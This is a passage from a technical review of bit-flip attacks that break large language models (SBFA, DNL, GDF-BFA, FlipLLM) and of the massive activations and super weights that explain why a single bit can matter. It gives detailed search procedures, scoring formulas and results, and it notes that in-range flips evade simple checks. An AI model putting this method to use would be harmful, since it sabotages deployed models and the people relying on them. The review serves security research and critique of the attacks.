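The three remaining exponent bits shrink the weight and change it by less than 0.5. The sign flip is therefore the largest allowed change, and the search would choose it for this weight. (The printed example also calls the last flip in the table a flip of the sign bit, which is a slip.)

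For small weights, which are the great majority, an exponent flip can cause a much larger change than a sign flip. A BF16 weight of 2^−9, about 0.002, in the same layer has the exponent field 01110110. Flipping the fifth bit from the left gives 01111110 and raises the weight to 0.5, which is still well within the range. That is a change of 0.498, more than 100 times the 0.004 change from a sign flip. FP32 has the same exponent field, so the same jump was possible in Qwen-1.8B, but an attack limited to sign bits could not use it.

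In INT8 the rule excludes much less, since the format itself keeps every weight within narrow limits.

The attack is "sneaky" only in that the flipped weight stays within the layer's normal range, so a check for out-of-range values will not find it. A model that suddenly gets every question wrong is still easy to notice. The limits of the range are also loose because they depend on the layer's two most extreme weights. A single unusually large weight therefore lets every other weight in the layer change more without exceeding them.

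### Ranking billions of weights

Each weight gets an ImpactScore, the absolute value of its gradient times the largest change that the range rule allows:

ImpactScore = |∂*L*/∂*w*| × max |Δ*w*|.

If the weight of 0.5 in the example had a gradient of 0.02, its score would be 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The score is the absolute value of the first-order estimate of the change in loss. Das and colleagues, whose GenBFA search needed three flips, instead added a weight's normalised gradient to its normalised magnitude, which does not account for how much the flip changes the weight.

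The second factor can reverse the order of two weights. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.1 but can only change by 0.01, and another has a gradient of 0.01 but can change by 0.5. Although the first has a much larger gradient, the second has the higher ImpactScore (0.005 versus 0.001).

To score a weight, the search has to flip each of its bits and check the results against the range, and Qwen3-14B has 14.8 billion weights. Guo and colleagues avoid nearly all of this work with a shortcut called SKIP, which works by capping each weight's score. An allowed flip cannot change a weight by more than the width of its layer's range, so the weight's score cannot exceed its gradient times that width.

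The search keeps a list of the 100 best candidates so far. It goes through the layers one at a time, taking the weights in each layer from largest gradient to smallest. Suppose a layer's weights range from −1 to 1, a width of 2, and the lowest score on the list is 0.06. A weight with a gradient of 0.025 can score at most 0.025 × 2 = 0.05, which is too low for the list. The weights after it have even smaller gradients, so the search skips the rest of the layer.

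On Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of scores to compute from 14.8 billion to 15,569. The shortcut loses no accuracy, because it only skips weights that could not have made the list. The search still needs a gradient for every weight and has to sort them.

The printed pseudocode would not produce this saving. It lets the search skip only when the list holds more than 100 candidates, but it trims the list to 100 after every addition, so the search never skips. According to the text, the search may skip once the list is full, and the team's program presumably works that way.

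### Why the top 100 need testing

Like any estimate from gradients, the score can be badly wrong for large changes. Over a longer distance the slope of the loss itself changes, and the next term of the approximation takes this into account:

Δ*L* ≈ *g* × Δ*w* + ½ × *h* × (Δ*w*)²,

where *g* is the gradient and *h* is how fast the gradient changes. With *g* = 0.01, *h* = 4 and Δ*w* = 0.5, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.5, a hundred times as large. A ranking based on the first term alone would miss almost all of the damage. Even the second term is not enough when one wrong weight disturbs every later layer.

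Like the score Das and colleagues used, ImpactScore ignores direction, so a flip that should lower the loss can rank as high as one that should raise it.

Testing every bit instead is out of the question. On Qwen3-14B, one candidate took Guo and colleagues about 7.9 seconds to test. At that speed, the model's 237 billion bits would take around 59,000 years. So they use the score as a filter and measure the effect of whatever passes it. One round of the attack works like this:

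1. Compute the gradients on 200 example questions from the target task.
2. Use ImpactScore and SKIP to find the 100 most promising weights, each with its largest allowed flip.
3. Flip each candidate alone, measure the model's accuracy on 100 questions, and restore the bit.
4. Keep the flip that lowered accuracy the most. If accuracy is now below chance, stop. If not, start again on the damaged model, for up to 500 rounds.

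The filter is rough. When the team attacked Qwen2.5-7B in BF16 using MMLU, it found eight critical bits, so more than nine in ten of the candidates failed to break the model by themselves. For Qwen3-1.7B, it found 53. These counts cannot exceed 100 and leave out any harmful bit that the score ranked too low, so they are a poor guide to the total number of critical bits in a model.

### One flip, with some exceptions

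The team attacked seven models from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's LLaMA and Google's Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights each. With BF16 weights, a single flip reduced accuracy to zero in all 14 cases (seven models on two tests, MMLU and SST-2).

The team converted the models to INT8 with BitsAndBytes, a widely used software library. It leaves some small sets of values, such as biases and normalisation weights, in 16-bit format because they take up little memory. The team therefore ran each INT8 attack twice, once where only the INT8 weights could change and once, called "mixed", where the 16-bit values could change as well. Mixed attacks succeeded with one flip in all 14 cases, and attacks on INT8 weights alone did so in 11 of 14. The table shows a selection of results that includes all three exceptions.

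| Model | Test | What the attack may change | Accuracy before and after | Flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU | BF16 weights | 53% → 0% | 1 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | BF16 weights | 68% → 0% | 1 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | INT8 weights only | 69% → 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU | BF16 weights | 77% → 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU | INT8 weights only | 79% → 8% | 1 |
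| Qwen3-4B | SST-2 | INT8 weights only | 97% → 0% | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | SST-2 | mixed | 97% → 15% | 1 |
| Gemma3-12B | MMLU | BF16 weights | 72% → 0% | 1 |
| Gemma3-12B | MMLU | INT8 weights only | 64% → 4% | 5 |
| Gemma3-12B | MMLU | mixed | 73% → 0% | 1 |
| Gemma3-12B | SST-2 | INT8 weights only | 98% → 43% | 7 |

Gemma3-12B was the only model in which no single INT8 flip worked on either test. Five flips, however, cut its MMLU accuracy to 4%. On SST-2, the attack ended after seven flips with accuracy at 43%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on 100 questions.

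When the search also included the 16-bit values, it found 22 flips that each broke Gemma3-12B on MMLU. Almost all of them must be in the 16-bit values, because any INT8 weight among the top 100 of the mixed search would also have been among the top 100 of the INT8-only search, where no single flip was critical. A few exceptions are possible because the two searches may have used different example questions. Converting a model like this to INT8 may therefore protect most of its weights but still leave it open to attack through a few small vectors. Guo and colleagues consider the mixed attack more realistic because the deployed model contains both kinds of values.

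### Running time, other tasks and the most vulnerable matrix

The whole search took about 12 minutes for Qwen3-1.7B and 18 minutes for Qwen3-14B on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Step | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loading the model and data | 50 s | 76 s |
| Computing gradients | 23 s | 67 s |
| Ranking the candidates | 75 s | 138 s |
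| Testing 100 candidates | 559 s | 788 s |

The larger model has over eight times as many weights, but the search took only 1.5 times as long because most of the time went into testing, which is fixed at 100 candidates with 100 questions each. These times are for one round, and each additional flip requires repeating everything except the loading. Model size is no longer an obstacle to the search for an attacker who has a copy of the weights.

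The flips also damaged performance on tasks not used in the search. The team used MMLU questions to find flips in two BF16 models, then tested the altered models on SST-2, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and ARC-Easy (multiple-choice questions in school science).

| Model | SST-2 | GSM8K | ARC-Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 79% → 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95% → 0% | 62% → 0% | 83% → 41% |

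On ARC-Easy, both models stayed above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so neither attack succeeded there by the study's own criterion. Accuracy still fell greatly, but Qwen3-8B's 41% suggests that it kept some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The zeros on SST-2, like those in the GenBFA results, are below chance. The team counted only exact matches with the reference answer, so the models may have stopped answering in the expected form.

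The critical bits in Gemma3-12B clustered in layers 11 to 17. In LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, many were in a single matrix, the down-projection of layer 1 (the second layer, since the numbering starts at 0). To test whether guarding that matrix would be enough to defend the model, the team repeated the search with the matrix off limits. They still found 18 critical bits, most of them in the down-projection of layer 0, and flipping any one of them reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

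Protecting one matrix is therefore not enough for this model. The team did not also exclude the second matrix, so the experiment does not show how many matrices an owner would have to protect.

### How far to trust the counts

The reported results are the best of three runs with different random seeds. This is reasonable for judging what an attacker can do, since an attacker can search offline as often as necessary and use the best result. It is less suitable for measuring how fragile a model is, and the team does not report how often a single run succeeded.

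Each accuracy figure comes from 100 questions, which for MMLU is fewer than two for each of its 57 subjects. Scores from such small samples vary, even for the same model. The results table lists every INT8 model's accuracy before the attack twice, once for each version of the attack. Gemma3-12B scored 64% on MMLU in one row and 73% in the other, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 63% and 73%.

An error of ten points hardly matters when accuracy drops from 70% to zero. It matters more for the number of critical bits, which depends on whether the model scores above or below 25% after each candidate flip. If a flip leaves the model guessing, its true accuracy is 25%. On 100 questions it will score below 25% a little less than half the time, and only then will the flip count as critical.

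The published counts also disagree with each other.

- For Qwen-1.8B on SST-2, the table lists 74 critical bits and the text 71.
- For Qwen3-4B in INT8 on MMLU, the table lists two and the text three. Three is the table's figure for the mixed attack.
- For LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct under the mixed attack, the main table lists four critical bits on MMLU and 13 on SST-2. A second table, which compares SBFA with older methods, lists 39 and three.

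The last disagreement is the most serious. The second table lists the model as "Llama3-8B-Instruct", but its caption gives LLaMA3.1, so the team may have tested two models. If they tested only one, the count changed almost tenfold in one direction and fourfold in the other between two runs of the same attack.

The main finding still holds, because a single critical bit is enough to establish it and the team found at least one in every BF16 model. But the counts are too unstable for close comparisons between models. The number of critical bits still matters in a real attack because not every memory cell can flip, so an attacker with 50 bits to choose from is much more likely to find a usable one than an attacker with two.

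An independent test of SBFA would help. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) re-tested five bit selectors, including the one by Das and colleagues, but not SBFA.

### What separates 500 harmless flips from one fatal one

Guo and colleagues also attacked Qwen-1.8B, the model that had withstood 500 sign flips. They used the same test and number format, and for comparison they ran Progressive Bit Search with and without the range rule.

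| Search | Bits it may flip | Flips | SST-2 accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient search from June 2025 | sign bits only | 500 | 94% |
| Progressive Bit Search | any | 4 | 73% |
| Progressive Bit Search with the range rule | any that keep the weight in range | 13 | 1% |
| SBFA | any that keep the weight in range | 1 | 0% |

The choice of allowed bits explains most of the contradiction. The June search and Progressive Bit Search with the range rule both follow the gradient. The June search could only reverse signs, and its 500 flips had almost no effect. Progressive Bit Search could also flip exponent bits, and it needed 13 flips to bring accuracy down to 1%. Different teams wrote the two programs, so other differences may have played a part, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the exponent bits.

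Without the range rule, the search chose flips that pushed weights close to the largest number FP32 can hold. At the fourth flip, the loss calculation failed with a numerical error while accuracy was still 73%. The team had introduced the range rule to make the attack harder to notice, but it also kept the model running long enough for the search to break it.

The drop from 13 flips to one must come from how SBFA ranks and tests its candidates. *Ghosting Your LLM* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the older search as trying flips on the weights with the largest gradients, so it can overlook a weight that has a modest gradient but whose value could change a lot. The older search also takes only one candidate from each layer. SBFA ranks all the weights in one list, so dozens of candidates can come from a single matrix, and it measures how each one affects accuracy. In Qwen-1.8B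 it found more than 70 bits that could each break the model alone. The older search chose none of them in its first round, since it needed more than one flip.

Guo and colleagues changed the ranking and the testing together, so their experiments do not show which change mattered more. An experiment that kept the gradient ranking but tested the top 100 weights individually would have separated the two effects.

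In Guo and colleagues' comparison table, the entry for single critical bits under GenBFA is "F", for "failed", which is misleading because Das and colleagues reported no test of single bits. Guo and colleagues also ran Progressive Bit Search without the range rule on the INT8 version of the LLaMA model with eight billion weights. It brought MMLU accuracy to zero with three flips, the same number that Das and colleagues needed with GenBFA. The older search therefore works at this scale, at least when the model breaks after a few rounds, though Guo and colleagues do not report how long it took.

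By November 2025, the results from the two lines of work agreed. In *Ghosting Your LLM*, Almalky and colleagues reported that a single bit flip was enough to break a language model in most of their tests, and they found the bit without computing gradients.

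## Late 2025 and 2026: finding critical bits without data or gradients

Most of the searches described so far need gradients and example questions as well as the weights, and an owner can try to withhold the gradients and questions. The defence by Nazari and colleagues makes the gradients misleading, and a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records will not publish those records. Such measures are much less useful against an attacker who needs neither gradients nor data.

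Das and colleagues had already found their three bits from weight magnitude alone, but their search still required running the model thousands of times on test questions. The least demanding later method never runs the model.

### Flipping the largest weights in the first layers

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a method called Deep Neural Lesion (DNL). Galil and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2025, but the language-model results must come from a later revision, because two of the three models are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released that April.

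DNL assumes an attacker who can read and change the stored weights but has no data. It ranks the weights in the first few layers by absolute value and flips the sign bits of the largest ones.

The argument for this score comes from research on pruning, which deletes the weights a network can most easily do without. In a fully trained network the average gradient is close to zero, so most of the change in loss comes from the second-order term, ½ × *h* × (Δ*w*)², where *h* is how fast the gradient changes. A sign flip changes *w* by −2*w*, which gives

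Δ*L* ≈ ½ × *h* × (−2*w*)² = 2*hw*².

If *h* is about the same for all the weights in a layer, the damage grows with the square of the weight. Reversing a weight of 0.5 then does about 25 times as much damage as reversing one of 0.1.

The preference for early layers rests mainly on experiments with image classifiers. In ShuffleNetV2, one of these classifiers, the largest weights are in the late layers. Reversing the sign of the largest weight in the whole network reduced accuracy by 0.13%, while reversing the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. Galil and colleagues give much the same explanation as Rakin and colleagues, that errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

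A second version, 1P-DNL, adds one forward and one backward pass on a single random input. For a language model, the input is a string of random tokens. If *g* is the gradient of the sum of the model's outputs with respect to *w*, the score is

*S* = |*w*| + |*gw* + ½*g*²*w*²|.

Here *g*² stands in for *h*, which would take much longer to compute. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1 scores about 0.55, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 10 scores 1.6. A small weight can therefore rank above a large one if the outputs depend on it strongly.

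The second part of this score is a poor estimate of a sign flip's effect because it is calculated for a change of +*w*, which would double the weight. A sign flip changes the weight by −2*w*, for which the same approximation gives −2*gw* + 2*g*²*w*². When *gw* is −2, the published term is 0 and the corrected term is 12, so 1P-DNL can overlook weights whose sign flips would change the outputs a great deal.

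### Two flips in a model with 30 billion weights

Galil and colleagues tested three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on 50 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The models' weights were in floating-point format. One model, Nemotron Nano, is Nvidia's reasoning version of LLaMA3.1-8B. The table gives accuracies calculated from the relative losses in the paper.

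| Model | Layers searched | Accuracy before | After DNL | After 1P-DNL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | first five | 78% | 0% (2 flips) | 0% (4 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | first five | 86% | 84% (30 flips) | 4% (28 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | all | 86% | 0% (14 flips) | 4% (4 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | first five | 94% | 0% (32 flips) | 0% (17 flips) |

Random sign flips in the first five layers did much less damage. Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 70% after 27 of them, and Nemotron Nano scored 92% after 100.

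Neither the preference for early layers nor the extra pass always helps. When the search covered all layers, Qwen3-4B broke with far fewer flips, but the other two models were harder to break. DNL then needed 7 flips for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 87 for Nemotron Nano, and 1P-DNL failed to remove 90% of either model's accuracy with up to 100 flips. An attacker who has no data and cannot run the model cannot tell which setting works.

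These results show that sign flips can ruin a language model if the attacker picks the right weights, even though 500 sign flips left Qwen-1.8B almost unharmed in the June 2025 test. The two tests are not equivalent, however, because Qwen-1.8B only had to label a sentence as positive or negative, while the reasoning models had to write long solutions. Galil and colleagues think that small errors build up in long outputs because each new token depends on the ones the model has already written.

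Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feed-forward blocks consists of many parallel networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The two fatal sign flips were in the down-projections of two experts, one in layer 1 and one in layer 3. They were fatal even though the model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for any one token, which might be expected to limit the effect of damage to a single expert.

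A test that flipped an exponent bit in the same layer-3 expert suggests how the damage spreads. Only about 4% of the tokens in the example passed through that expert, including some in the prompt. The model wrote gibberish from the first token of its answer, even though the router did not send the first several answer tokens through the damaged expert. Attention presumably carried the error over from the prompt. This is a single example, and the flip turned the weight into infinity or NaN, which a simple check of the weights would catch.

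Exponent flips were generally far more destructive. A single flip in the first five layers, chosen by either method, reduced each of the three models to 0%. Even a randomly chosen exponent flip cut Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%. If that random flip was typical, an attacker who can flip exponent bits in a floating-point model has little need for a method of selecting them.

The results on smaller text classifiers are harder to interpret. In attacks of 10 to 100 sign flips, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa lost an average of 70% to 83% of their accuracy on three two-label tasks. A broken classifier should still be right about half the time on such a task, but if DistilBERT loses 83% of its original 91% accuracy, it is right only 15% of the time. Galil and colleagues do not explain how the models could do so much worse than guessing.

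### Public text instead of the victim's data

*Ghosting Your LLM*, which Almalky and colleagues later retitled *Invisible Hands*, presents a "gradient-data-free bit-flip attack" (GDF-BFA). The attack runs the model only forwards, on text that anyone can download. It looks for activation outliers, which are internal values far larger than those around them, and proceeds as follows.

1. Run a copy of the model on public text. The main experiments used WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
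2. For each layer ℓ, compute the layer vulnerability index |σ(*h*ℓ) − σ(*h*ℓ₋₁)|, where σ(*h*ℓ) is the standard deviation of the values leaving that layer. Choose the layer with the highest index, which is the one that changes the spread of the values most.
3. In that layer, give each weight a weight vulnerability index, |*W*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*A*ⱼ‖. *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input *j* to output *i*, and ‖*A*ⱼ‖ is the overall size of input *j* (the square root of its summed squares) across the text.
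4. Take the weights with the highest indices, flip the top bit of each one alone, and measure the perplexity. Keep the flip that works best, and repeat until perplexity reaches 100.

A weight of 0.5 whose input has size 2 gets an index of 1, while a smaller weight of 0.05 gets an index of 5 because its input is an outlier of size 100.

The index suits floating-point sign flips well, because such a flip changes the weight by twice its magnitude, and the output error is that change times the input. It suits INT8 less well, because the change there does not depend on the weight's magnitude.

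GDF-BFA needs no backward pass and no text from the victim's own application. To run the search, the attacker still needs a copy of the model with its architecture and weights, a computer that can run it, and some ordinary text. The attacker also has to find the chosen weights in the victim's memory. Because the search still uses text, Wang and colleagues group GDF-BFA with the methods that use data.

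The table shows the INT8 results from the paper's first version.

| Model | Flips | WikiText-2 perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1 | 12.3 → 1,493 | 41.4% → 22.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 3 | 11.0 → 545 | 52.1% → 24.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 1 | 14.5 → 32,048 | 61.5% → 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 12.2 → 1,752 | 58.9% → 24.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 21.0 → 391 | 72.7% → 26.6% |

One flip was also enough for all four models tested in FP16 and two of the three tested in a 4-bit format, bringing the total to 9 of 12 cases. The FP16 results are hard to compare with others because the paper does not specify whether "most significant bit" means the sign bit or the top exponent bit. The 4-bit models needed no more flips than the same models in INT8, whereas GenBFA had needed several times as many for 4-bit models as for INT8 ones. But the 4-bit version of LLaMA2-13B barely crossed the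 threshold, with a perplexity of 105, and it still scored 40.5% on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense on which guessing would score about 25%.

In Almalky and colleagues' tables, LLaMA3-8B is the only INT8 model whose perplexity on WikiText-2 rose more than 500-fold, and Qwen3-8B's rose about 19-fold. These results do not support their statement that perplexity rose more than 500-fold in the quantised models.

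The choice of public text made little difference. With C4, a collection of web pages, the search produced the same results as with WikiText-2 for both LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, so it had almost certainly chosen the same bits. But when the search measured perplexity on a third collection, Penn Treebank, it picked a different bit in LLaMA2-7B, which raised WikiText-2 perplexity to 3,149. That is twice the damage from the bit chosen using WikiText-2, so the original search had not found the worst one. The choice of weight matters more than the choice of layer. In LLaMA2-7B, up to 100 random flips inside the most vulnerable layer did no visible harm.

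Almalky and colleagues claim two further advantages, and neither has much support. They write that their attack needs one run for any number of tasks, while GenBFA and SBFA need a new run for each. Yet Das and colleagues, and later Guo and colleagues, found that bits chosen on one task also did great damage on others. Almalky and colleagues also expect the vulnerable locations to stay the same after fine-tuning, but they tested only the original models, on several benchmarks.

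The method saves memory, but probably less than they suggest. They estimate that computing gradients for LLaMA3-8B takes 68 gigabytes (16 for the weights, 32 for the gradients and 20 for activations) and that their method needs an eighth to a tenth of that. This is at most 8.5 gigabytes, less than the 16-bit weights alone take up, so the estimate could only apply to a quantised model. They also based the 68-gigabyte estimate on batches of 16 long texts. Guo and colleagues computed gradients for a model with 14.8 billion weights on a single 80-gigabyte card by processing one example at a time.

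### Reinforcement learning instead of evolution

Khalil and Hoque (2025) tried to speed up the search with *FlipLLM*, which still uses gradients and test questions. FlipLLM first scores and tests weights much as AttentionBreaker does, and keeps the layer where accuracy falls furthest. It then replaces AttentionBreaker's evolutionary algorithm with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward.

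The state is the current set of weights whose top bits are flipped. The agent has three actions: it can add a weight to the set, remove one, or swap one for another from the shortlist. After each action, FlipLLM measures the model's accuracy *a* on a sample of questions. If the set contains *n* weights, the reward is

*r* = −(1 − *a*)/*n*.

The agent keeps a table of values *Q*, which estimate the total future reward of each action in each state. After every step it updates the entry for the action it took:

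*Q* ← 0.9 × *Q* + 0.1 × (*r* + 0.9 × the highest *Q* in the new state).

Most of the time it chooses the action with the highest *Q*, and one time in ten it explores at random.

The minus sign in the reward is presumably a mistake. Five flips that reduce accuracy to zero would earn −0.2, while five that leave it at 70% would earn −0.06, so an agent maximising reward would choose the less harmful set. Without the minus sign, small, destructive sets would earn the highest rewards, as Khalil and Hoque intend.

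The pseudocode also cannot produce the published results. For LLaMA3.1-8B, it starts from 8,000 weights and takes 50 steps with one action each. Removing one weight per step would leave 7,950 flips, but the paper reports five. The team's program must do more in each step than the pseudocode shows.

Khalil and Hoque also ran their own implementation of GenBFA on the same machines, with all models in INT8.

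| Model | Flips, both methods | GenBFA search | FlipLLM search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 5 | 43 hours | 18 hours |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 6 | 42 hours | 26 hours |
| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 | 48 hours | 22 hours |

FlipLLM was faster in every case but never needed fewer flips. The five flips it found cut LLaMA3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 69.9% to about 0.2%. Khalil and Hoque call this "near-random", although guessing would score 25%. They also describe DeepSeek-V2 as a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights, but the versions DeepSeek released have about 16 billion and 236 billion, so it is unclear which model they attacked.

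The 43 hours for GenBFA is surprisingly long. Khalil and Hoque say GenBFA tests each candidate on only four questions. Das and colleagues' settings imply about 8,000 trials, or 32,000 questions, which would take about 45 minutes at the speed Guo and colleagues reported for a larger model. Longer prompts would add to this, but the gap is so large that the comparison may reflect how the team implemented GenBFA as much as the algorithm itself.

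Their gradient-based baseline raises a similar doubt. It needed 850 flips to break LLaMA3.1-8B, whereas Guo and colleagues' version of Progressive Bit Search needed three on a LLaMA model of the same size. Guo and colleagues let the search change a few 16-bit values, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

To show that learning helps, Khalil and Hoque compared the agent with a greedy search, which always takes the action with the best immediate reward. The greedy search ended with 15 flips, but it ran for 12 hours and the agent for 18, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. The initial ranking probably matters more. Khalil and Hoque estimate that the agent would have ended with about 500 flips if it had started from randomly chosen weights in the same layer. Ranking by magnitude alone gave 7.1 flips on average, ranking by gradient alone gave 6.4, and ranking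 by a mixture of the two gave 5.0. So gradients helped a little here, unlike in Das and colleagues' test.

FlipLLM's count, like GenBFA's, is only an upper limit on the number of flips needed. On LLaMA3.1-8B, one or two of its chosen flips did little harm, and accuracy collapsed at the fourth or fifth. Guo and colleagues had already broken the INT8 version of that model with a single flip, using SBFA. FlipLLM mostly selected attention and normalisation weights, whereas SBFA found many of LLaMA3.1-8B's critical bits in down-projections.

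### What less knowledge costs the attacker

All of these methods require access to the model's weights. The table lists their other requirements and compares how many bits they flip in LLaMA models with 8 billion parameters, the closest they have to a common target.

| Method | Needed besides the weights | Search cost | Flips on an 8-billion-weight LLaMA model | Largest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
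| GenBFA | test questions; gradients optional | 43 hours in Khalil and Hoque's re-run | 3 (INT8); 5 in the re-run | 8 billion |
| FlipLLM | test questions and gradients | 18 hours | 5 (INT8) | 8 billion |
| SBFA | example questions and gradients | 12 to 18 minutes for one flip | 1 (INT8 or BF16) | 14.8 billion |
| GDF-BFA | public text and forward passes | not reported | 1 (INT8, 4-bit or FP16) | 13 billion |
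| 1P-DNL | one forward and one backward pass on random tokens | the two passes and a sort | 17 (floating-point, sign bits only) | 30 billion |
| DNL | nothing | a sort | 32 (floating-point, sign bits only) | 30 billion |

The evidence does not show that hiding gradients or private data forces an attacker to flip more bits. The two DNL methods have high flip counts partly because they flip only sign bits. When exponent flips were allowed, either method broke the same LLaMA-based model with one flip. GDF-BFA can also succeed with one flip, without using gradients.

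Comparisons within a single study are the fairest. DNL and 1P-DNL were tested on the same models and questions, as were the targeted and random sign flips. FlipLLM and the re-run of GenBFA used the same models, format and hardware, but tested candidates on different numbers of questions.

Flip counts from different papers are much less comparable because the searches stop at different points. GDF-BFA stops at a perplexity of 100, GenBFA usually at about 1,100, and SBFA when accuracy falls below chance. The papers also score answers differently. Guo and colleagues require an exact match, so a model that writes nonsense scores zero. Almalky and colleagues use software that picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a ruined model still scores about 25% on MMLU.

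The DNL paper compares the attack with older ones on image classifiers, but its main text describes the networks as INT8, while its appendix gives the same figures for full-precision networks. The format matters because a sign flip turns the largest floating-point weight into its exact opposite, but takes the largest INT8 weight from 127 to −1, which is only about half as large a change. Wang and colleagues re-tested DNL and GDF-BFA under common conditions and found that nearly all of the selected bits did little harm. However, they flipped one bit at a time and used INT8, a format DNL was not designed for.

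## Why one weight can matter so much

The searches described so far find harmful bits but do not explain why one bit among billions can do so much harm. Part of the answer is a single multiplication. A weight matrix computes each output as a sum of inputs times weights. If the weight *w* between an input *x* and one output changes by *d*, that output changes by

(*w* + *d*)*x* − *wx* = *dx*,

and the other outputs of the matrix stay as they were. The damage therefore depends as much on the input as on the change in the weight. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, base their explanation of one-bit failures on this relation. A flip is most dangerous when a large change in a weight meets an activation outlier.

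### From one wrong output to a wrong answer

In the earlier INT8 example, a sign flip turned a weight of 0.05 into −1.23, so *d* is −1.28. The output falls by 0.128 if the input is 0.1, and by 640 if the input is 500.

When the matrix is a down-projection, the model adds this output directly to the main stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so the error stays there unless one of them happens to cancel it. Each later block takes a normalised copy of the stream as input. Most current models normalise the vector by dividing it by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate). The table shows the effect on a simplified vector whose 4,096 coordinates all equal 0.2 before the error is added.

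| | No error | Input of 0.1 | Input of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in one coordinate | 0 | −0.128 | −640 |
| That coordinate after normalisation | 1 | 0.36 | −64 |
| Each other coordinate after normalisation | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

With the small input, later layers receive one slightly wrong number, while with the large one they receive one huge number and every other value in the vector is 50 times smaller. The huge number can't exceed 64, the square root of 4,096, however large the error gets. An error of 10^38 would give the next layer much the same input as an error of 640, if the arithmetic did not overflow first. This may be why the flips chosen by Guo and colleagues, which keep every weight within its layer's normal range, are as destructive as far larger ones.

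Attention then computes its queries, keys and values from the distorted vector. A wrong key for this token changes how much later tokens attend to it, and a wrong value changes what they receive from it, so the error spreads to other tokens.

The multiplication is exact, and the effect of normalisation follows from its formula. Evidence for the other steps comes mostly from undamaged models, which produce extremely large values even without a flipped bit. None of the studies below traces a single flipped bit through every step.

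### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of values in the residual stream of many models are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a short text were massive. These always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

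In LLaMA2-7B, these very large values appear abruptly in the main stream at the output of the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the layers in between add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, and that one or a few late blocks then cancel the large values by adding their opposites. Those blocks have learned to cancel these particular values, so they would probably not remove an error of a different size or in a different coordinate.

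Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that, after normalisation, the affected tokens' vectors had only two clearly non-zero numbers, which matches the arithmetic. In later layers, most attention went to these tokens. The other tokens received almost the same values from them whatever the text, so the massive activations work as a built-in constant.

To test how much depends on this constant, the team set the massive activations to zero only in the layer where they first appear. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, below the roughly 40% expected from guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Neither did replacing the massive activations with their averages, which confirms that the model needs their size but not any information in them. Every task relies on the same constant, which may also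 help explain why flipping bits chosen on one task ruins performance on others.

Whether massive activations cause the concentration of attention is disputed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing how the model normalises its values, and attention still concentrated on a few tokens. They could suppress either phenomenon without making the model worse at predicting text. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also questions the causal link. In the 2024 study, a small GPT-2 model trained with explicit constants in its attention blocks developed no massive activations and performed equally well. A finished model can collapse when its massive activations are removed, even though a model trained differently would not have needed them.

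### Super weights

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced massive activations to individual weights. The researchers looked for a layer in which both the input and the output of the down-projection contain a spike. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. One run on one prompt is enough to find a candidate, which the researchers then test by setting it to zero.

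In the original Llama-7B, zeroing one such weight raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.11% to 35.14%. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights left accuracy at 69.22%. The damaged model still scored above the roughly 29% that guessing would average on these tests, and it got 39.6% on ARC-Easy, so Yu and colleagues' description of it as guessing is slightly too strong.

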